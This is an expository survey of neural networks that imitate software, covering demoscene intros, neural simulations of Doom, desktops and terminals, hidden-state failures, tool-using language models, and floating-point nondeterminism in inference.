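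The operating system supplies some of the code that an intro would otherwise have to include. Intros for MS-DOS in the 1990s had to contain all their own graphics routines. Newer ones can use the system's 3D graphics, fonts and decompression software, and some use its speech synthesiser. Reunanen reports bitter arguments between people who wanted to write everything themselves and people who wanted the best possible result in 4,096 bytes. The meaning of "dependency" has also shifted. In *intro in 4k (demoscene)*, the developer pinebit says that such intros have "zero dependencies", but the intro described there uses OpenGL for its graphics, MIDI for its music and Windows functions for its window.

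Organisers deal with this by fixing the resource. According to the slides of *embers seminaari*, entries to the one-kilobyte contest at the Assembly 2012 festival had to run on a fresh installation of a modern operating system, with updates but no internet connection, and the organisers deleted every file in the entry except the program. The contest therefore measures something like K(x|r), where r is the standard installation. A network trained to reproduce an intro's pictures and sound wouldn't have that installation, so its weights would have to hold whatever the intro takes from the graphics and sound libraries, as well as the information in the intro's own code.

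Even a standard installation changes over time. Extreme space-saving methods depend on details of the operating system, and Reunanen notes that an update can stop old intros from working. The same file then no longer produces the same output.

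## Networks that imitate software and networks that call it

A video of an old intro preserves its pictures and sound even after an update stops the program from working. The video includes whatever the graphics and sound libraries added to that run, but not the program's code. Researchers have made similar recordings of thousands of hours of games, desktops and command lines, usually with a log of the keys and mouse movements, and have trained networks to produce the next picture. The output looks convincing for a while, but then a saved file disappears, a command is misspelled or an enemy appears that should not be there.

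### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the small generator runs in a window that shows its current value, and a key press hides the window and pauses the program. When the window returns 100 frames later, it should show the same value. A network that receives only the last 64 frames can do no better than assign each of the sixteen values a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. A network with a longer memory still has access to the value, so if it does no better, the cause is something other than the length of its memory.

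Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, write this distinction as a sum. They compare a network's average log loss with the lowest loss that anyone could reach from the whole history of screens and actions. The excess is

information in the history that the input leaves out + the network's own error on the input it gets.

The first term accounts for the 4 bits lost by the network with 64 frames, and the second accounts for the 4 bits lost by the network with the longer memory. Live inputs, such as a clock, appear in neither term because they raise every predictor's loss.

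The network's own error can still have several causes. The recordings may never have included the situation, the network may have too few layers to compute the answer, or training may have produced only an approximation. Only an experiment that changes one of these factors and keeps the others fixed can tell the causes apart.

### Doom from the last three seconds

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, trained a network called GameNGen to imitate the 1993 shooting game Doom. They first trained an automatic player and recorded its games, starting with its first random moves. They then trained GameNGen, an image generator, on 70 million frames from those recordings. It generates each new frame from the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play. During play, those frames are its own earlier outputs. It never receives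 the game's internal variables, such as the position of an enemy behind a wall.

When GameNGen was given real past frames, the next frame it generated was about as close to the real one as a low-quality JPEG is to the original image. Ten raters who saw 3.2-second clips of the game and the imitation side by side picked the real game 60% of the time. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Valevski and colleagues could often tell the imitation from the game within seconds because they knew its weaknesses. The clips were also too short to show whether events from a minute earlier still affected the imitation.

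Some of the game's state remains available to GameNGen for more than three seconds because it stays on screen. For example, GameNGen can use the counters for health and ammunition to predict whether the player has already cleared an area. These predictions are sometimes wrong. If a player keeps firing at nothing, GameNGen may produce an enemy, since the automatic player usually fired when enemies were present. GameNGen uses this correlation in place of the list of enemies that the real game keeps. The errors occur partly because three seconds of pictures often don't determine where the enemies are.

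A longer memory hardly helped in the tests, although it should have. On a standard measure of picture accuracy, versions of the network scored 20.9 decibels with one past frame, 22.0 with two and 22.4 with 64. Most frames look much like the one before, so this average may barely reflect the few that depend on something older. Valevski and colleagues suspect that using a longer memory would require a different architecture or training method, but their measurements don't show which.

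Two other failures have clearer causes. GameNGen makes mistakes in places that the automatic player never explored, which are in the game's map files but not in the recordings used for training. A comparison of two networks that differed only in their training recordings supports this explanation. In areas at a medium distance from the start, the network trained on the automatic player's games scored 20.2 decibels after three seconds, and the one trained on random moves scored 16.5.

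The other failure came from the training method. The network received real past frames during training but its own slightly wrong ones during play, so errors built up and the picture broke down after 20 to 30 frames. Adding random noise to the past frames during training taught the network to correct such errors, and the same architecture then stayed stable for minutes.

### A desktop with a saved folder

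In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate an Ubuntu desktop with four applications. They recorded about 1,000 hours of 30-second sessions, 120,000 with random mouse and keyboard input and 2,000 in which an AI agent used the desktop. At each step, NeuralOS receives the cursor position, the mouse buttons, the pressed keys and its previous frame. It also has a recurrent state, which can carry information for longer than any fixed window of frames.

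On average, NeuralOS drew the cursor within two pixels of the correct position, both horizontally and vertically. Rivard and colleagues also tested 730 moments when the screen changed a lot, such as when an application opened, and sorted the results into 73 categories. NeuralOS produced the right category 37.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always choosing the most common category. The true figure may be higher, because a real desktop takes a variable number of frames to respond, so some mismatches were only differences in timing.

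To test whether NeuralOS could keep track of saved files, Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it later. The training examples for this task had a delay of only 8 frames. In the tests, the folder reappeared 52% of the time after 64 frames, 60% after 128 and 62% after 256 (about 17 seconds). When nobody had created a folder, NeuralOS correctly showed none at least 97% of the time.

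If the memory were fading, recall should fall as the delay grows, but it doesn't. More likely, NeuralOS often fails to store the new folder in the first place. It had only 500 training examples with a new folder, and Rivard and colleagues don't report results with more, so the failure could come from the recordings, the network, or both. We also can't infer much from a 17-second delay about whether NeuralOS would remember a file saved yesterday.

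NeuralOS can't reliably show which characters a user types in the terminal. Rivard and colleagues attribute this to limited computation. The cause could also be that random key presses rarely form a working command, or that the network works on images compressed eightfold in each direction. No experiment separates these explanations. Web pages are a simpler case. NeuralOS has no internet connection, so neither more memory nor better training would let it show today's news.

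Rivard and colleagues also pasted a Doom icon into desktop recordings, inserted double-clicks and spliced in scenes from the game. From these recordings, NeuralOS learned to simulate opening, playing and closing Doom on a desktop where the game had never been installed. No single program had produced the recordings, so NeuralOS could learn only the behaviour they showed.

### Exact text and arithmetic

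*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine in which a network's internal state does the work of a computer's processor, memory and screen. The two prototypes are video generators, one for the command line and one for the desktop. The command-line data consist of about 1,100 hours of public recordings, cut into five-second clips, and about 128,000 clips that the researchers scripted. The network receives the first frame and a written description of the clip, and generates the rest.

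On the scripted clips, the network reached a character accuracy of 54% and got 31% of lines exactly right. These errors matter more than a few wrong pixels in a picture would, because one wrong character can turn a command into a different one. Image compression probably isn't the main cause, since Zhuge and colleagues found that terminal text of ordinary size stayed sharp after the pictures were compressed and restored. Missing information explains some of the errors on the public recordings. When the description spelled out the text on the screen instead of summarising it, picture accuracy rose from 21.9 to 26.9 decibels. For the scripted clips, the description already contains everything the user types, so the remaining errors must come from drawing the characters or working out what the commands print.

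Arithmetic tests the second of these. The network answered 4 of 100 simple problems correctly, although each problem was fully stated. It answered 83% correctly when the descriptions were rewritten, but a rewritten description can contain the answer, and about half of the training descriptions for arithmetic did. Zhuge and colleagues therefore conclude that the network can draw an answer it is given, and they don't count the gain as arithmetic. The network might have scored 4% because it has too little depth, or because its training rewards accurate pixels and a wrong digit changes very few of them. The report doesn't establish the cause.

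For the desktop, the network receives recent pixels and the mouse and keyboard events. It placed the cursor correctly only 8.7% of the time when given the cursor's position as two numbers, but 98.7% of the time when also given a picture of the cursor at that position. Both inputs specify the same position, so missing information didn't cause the low accuracy. The network had failed to learn how to turn coordinates into a picture, and the extra picture made most of that step unnecessary. Training on 110 hours of recordings of an AI agent using the desktop purposefully led to better video than training on either 1,000 hours of slow random input or 400 hours of fast random input. All these tests replayed logged inputs, with nobody reacting to what the network drew, so the results are weak evidence about long sessions.

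### State that leaves the screen

Liu and colleagues built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps to separate errors caused by missing information from other errors. Within a pair, the current screen and the next action are identical, but an earlier event makes the right result different. For example, a user might copy "red" in one case and "blue" in the other, then open the same empty note and press "paste". The networks describe the next screen as text or web code, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

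| Input to the network | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the raw history | 15.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a state estimated by a second model | 77.4% | 76.1% | 59.6% |
| The same, with the true hidden state | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The zeros are unavoidable, because identical inputs give identical answers. The history contains the missing information, but the networks made little use of it. They had learned to predict from the current screen, so a network trained on histories might do much better. Even when given the true state, the networks failed on 11% to 30% of the pairs, and missing information can't explain those failures.

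In *StateCraft*, Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026) added an explicit list of folders and their contents to an imitation of a file manager. A language model updates the list after each action, and a video generator draws the next frame from the list, the action and the past frames. They trained on 1,956 sessions of about 300 actions each and retrained NeuralOS on the same sessions. They gave every system the file names or the real picture at the first visit to a folder, so that the test did not measure whether a network could guess names it had not seen.

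On a similarity scale where 1 means identical pictures, StateCraft scored 0.85 inside the text areas of the main pane, the same video generator without the record scored 0.16, and NeuralOS scored 0.15. When a user returned to a folder after up to 512 actions, StateCraft's picture scored near 0.9 against its own earlier one. Most of the other systems scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and two unrelated folders would score about 0.5.

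This is strong evidence that an explicit record helps, but it doesn't prove that the other systems lacked memory capacity. StateCraft's language model learned from logs of the file manager's actual contents, which a screen recording doesn't include. People also had to decide in advance what kinds of things the record would hold.

Networks that generate scenes instead of desktops have similar trouble. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 of them. The hardest case was an object that changed without moving while the camera pointed elsewhere. When the camera returned, the object was in the wrong state or had disappeared.

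Objects that stay the same are easier. In *PAN 2* (2026), models scored between 65.9% and 96.8% on preserving objects that go out of view. PAN 2's own score rose from 86.6% to 91.1% in the training stage that introduced longer clips, which give objects time to leave the view and return. This suggests that the shorter clips had too few examples of this, though a training stage can change more than clip length. Storing old pictures isn't enough when the world changes. *From Pixels to States* (2026) notes that a game model that relies on stored pictures may restore a building the player has demolished.

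Sometimes the network has the state, but the software around it discards it. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) saved what three kinds of world model needed to continue, including the random number generator's state for some of them. When an interrupted run was restored, its output was byte-for-byte identical to that of an uninterrupted run. Corrupting only the random number generator's state made the result worse. In each case, a user would have seen lost memory, but retraining the network wouldn't have fixed it.

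Small error rates also add up. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) used an image generator to simulate desktops, and an automatic check found that 1,293 of 42,526 new screens, or 3.04%, didn't match the action. If such errors were independent, a session of 50 actions would have about a one in five chance of being error-free. The chance could be lower in real sessions, since each wrong screen becomes part of the next input.

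### Predicting the response as text

A language model can avoid having to draw letters by predicting a terminal's response as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two such models, trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, websites and other software. At each step, the model receives a description of the starting state, such as the files and installed packages, followed by all earlier actions and responses, and the new action. This gives it far more of the history than GameNGen, which receives only the last three seconds.

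The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* grades each response on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. These grades don't separate the possible causes of an error. Some details are unpredictable for any model. In one example from the training prompts, the output of a code library download includes a speed of 8.53 megabytes per second, which depends on the connection at that moment.

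A long history can also be hard to use. Deleting a file often prints nothing, and the deletion may matter only many commands later, when someone tries to open the file. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model write such changes into a separate record, which ordinary software checks before saving. Their system gave better responses than a model that received everything in one prompt. Like StateCraft, the system improves the imitation by restoring a part of the computer that the network was supposed to replace.

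### Calling the program instead

A network can also call real software to do the computation. To print the small generator's values, it only has to write the fifty-character program and send it to a Python interpreter. It can run the billion rounds of SHA-256 the same way, although nobody knows of a small network of fixed depth that computes them itself. It can also save files, which a real file system keeps after the session ends.

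The weights then hold only part of the description. If f is the function that the network and its tools compute together,

K(f) ≤ |interpreter| + |weights| + K(tools) + a small overhead,

where "interpreter" again means whatever runs the weights. Replacing a tool can change f although the weights stay the same. The expression 7/2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so the same network writing the same line of code can return two different answers. With a search engine, the answer can change from one day to the next.

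*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that tools let a model reach answers it could otherwise only guess. If a file contains 100 random bits, a model that can't open it has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of writing them correctly, while a model with file access can read them with one call. The argument is strongest for information of this kind and weaker for calculations, because a model could in principle write out the steps of a calculation itself, given enough time and space.

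*MathConstraint* (2026) measured the difference by testing the same models on 329 combinatorial problems, with and without a Python sandbox, a closed environment in which they could run code.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |

Letting the models run Python cut the gap between Claude and Gemini from 33 percentage points to about two, so much of the original gap came from the search, which a computer does easily. The models still had to write a program that described each problem correctly, and none of them solved every problem.

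### The hardware under the network

The output of a network that calls no tools can still depend on the processor and software that run it. Many networks use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only about eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. If each sum is rounded to this format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 both times, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give 258.

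The order of addition can depend on how many people are using a service. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors split the sums differently depending on the batch size. Other people's requests therefore act as a live input, although their text never enters the user's prompt.

The differences are tiny at first, but they matter when two possible next words have almost the same score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the top choice changes from "eggs" to "butter". The model then chooses every later word based on a different text, so the two answers can become very different even though it always picks the most probable word.

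*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the model always selecting the most probable next token. In BF16, accuracy on the test problems varied substantially between combinations. A more precise 16-bit format reduced the variation, and 32-bit numbers almost eliminated it, which shows that limited numerical precision was the cause.

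Higher precision makes a changed word less likely, but the order of the sums can still vary. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified dependence on batch size as a main reason language-model services give varying answers. Special low-level code can remove that dependence, and systems that use it have produced bit-for-bit identical outputs in repeated runs with changing batches.
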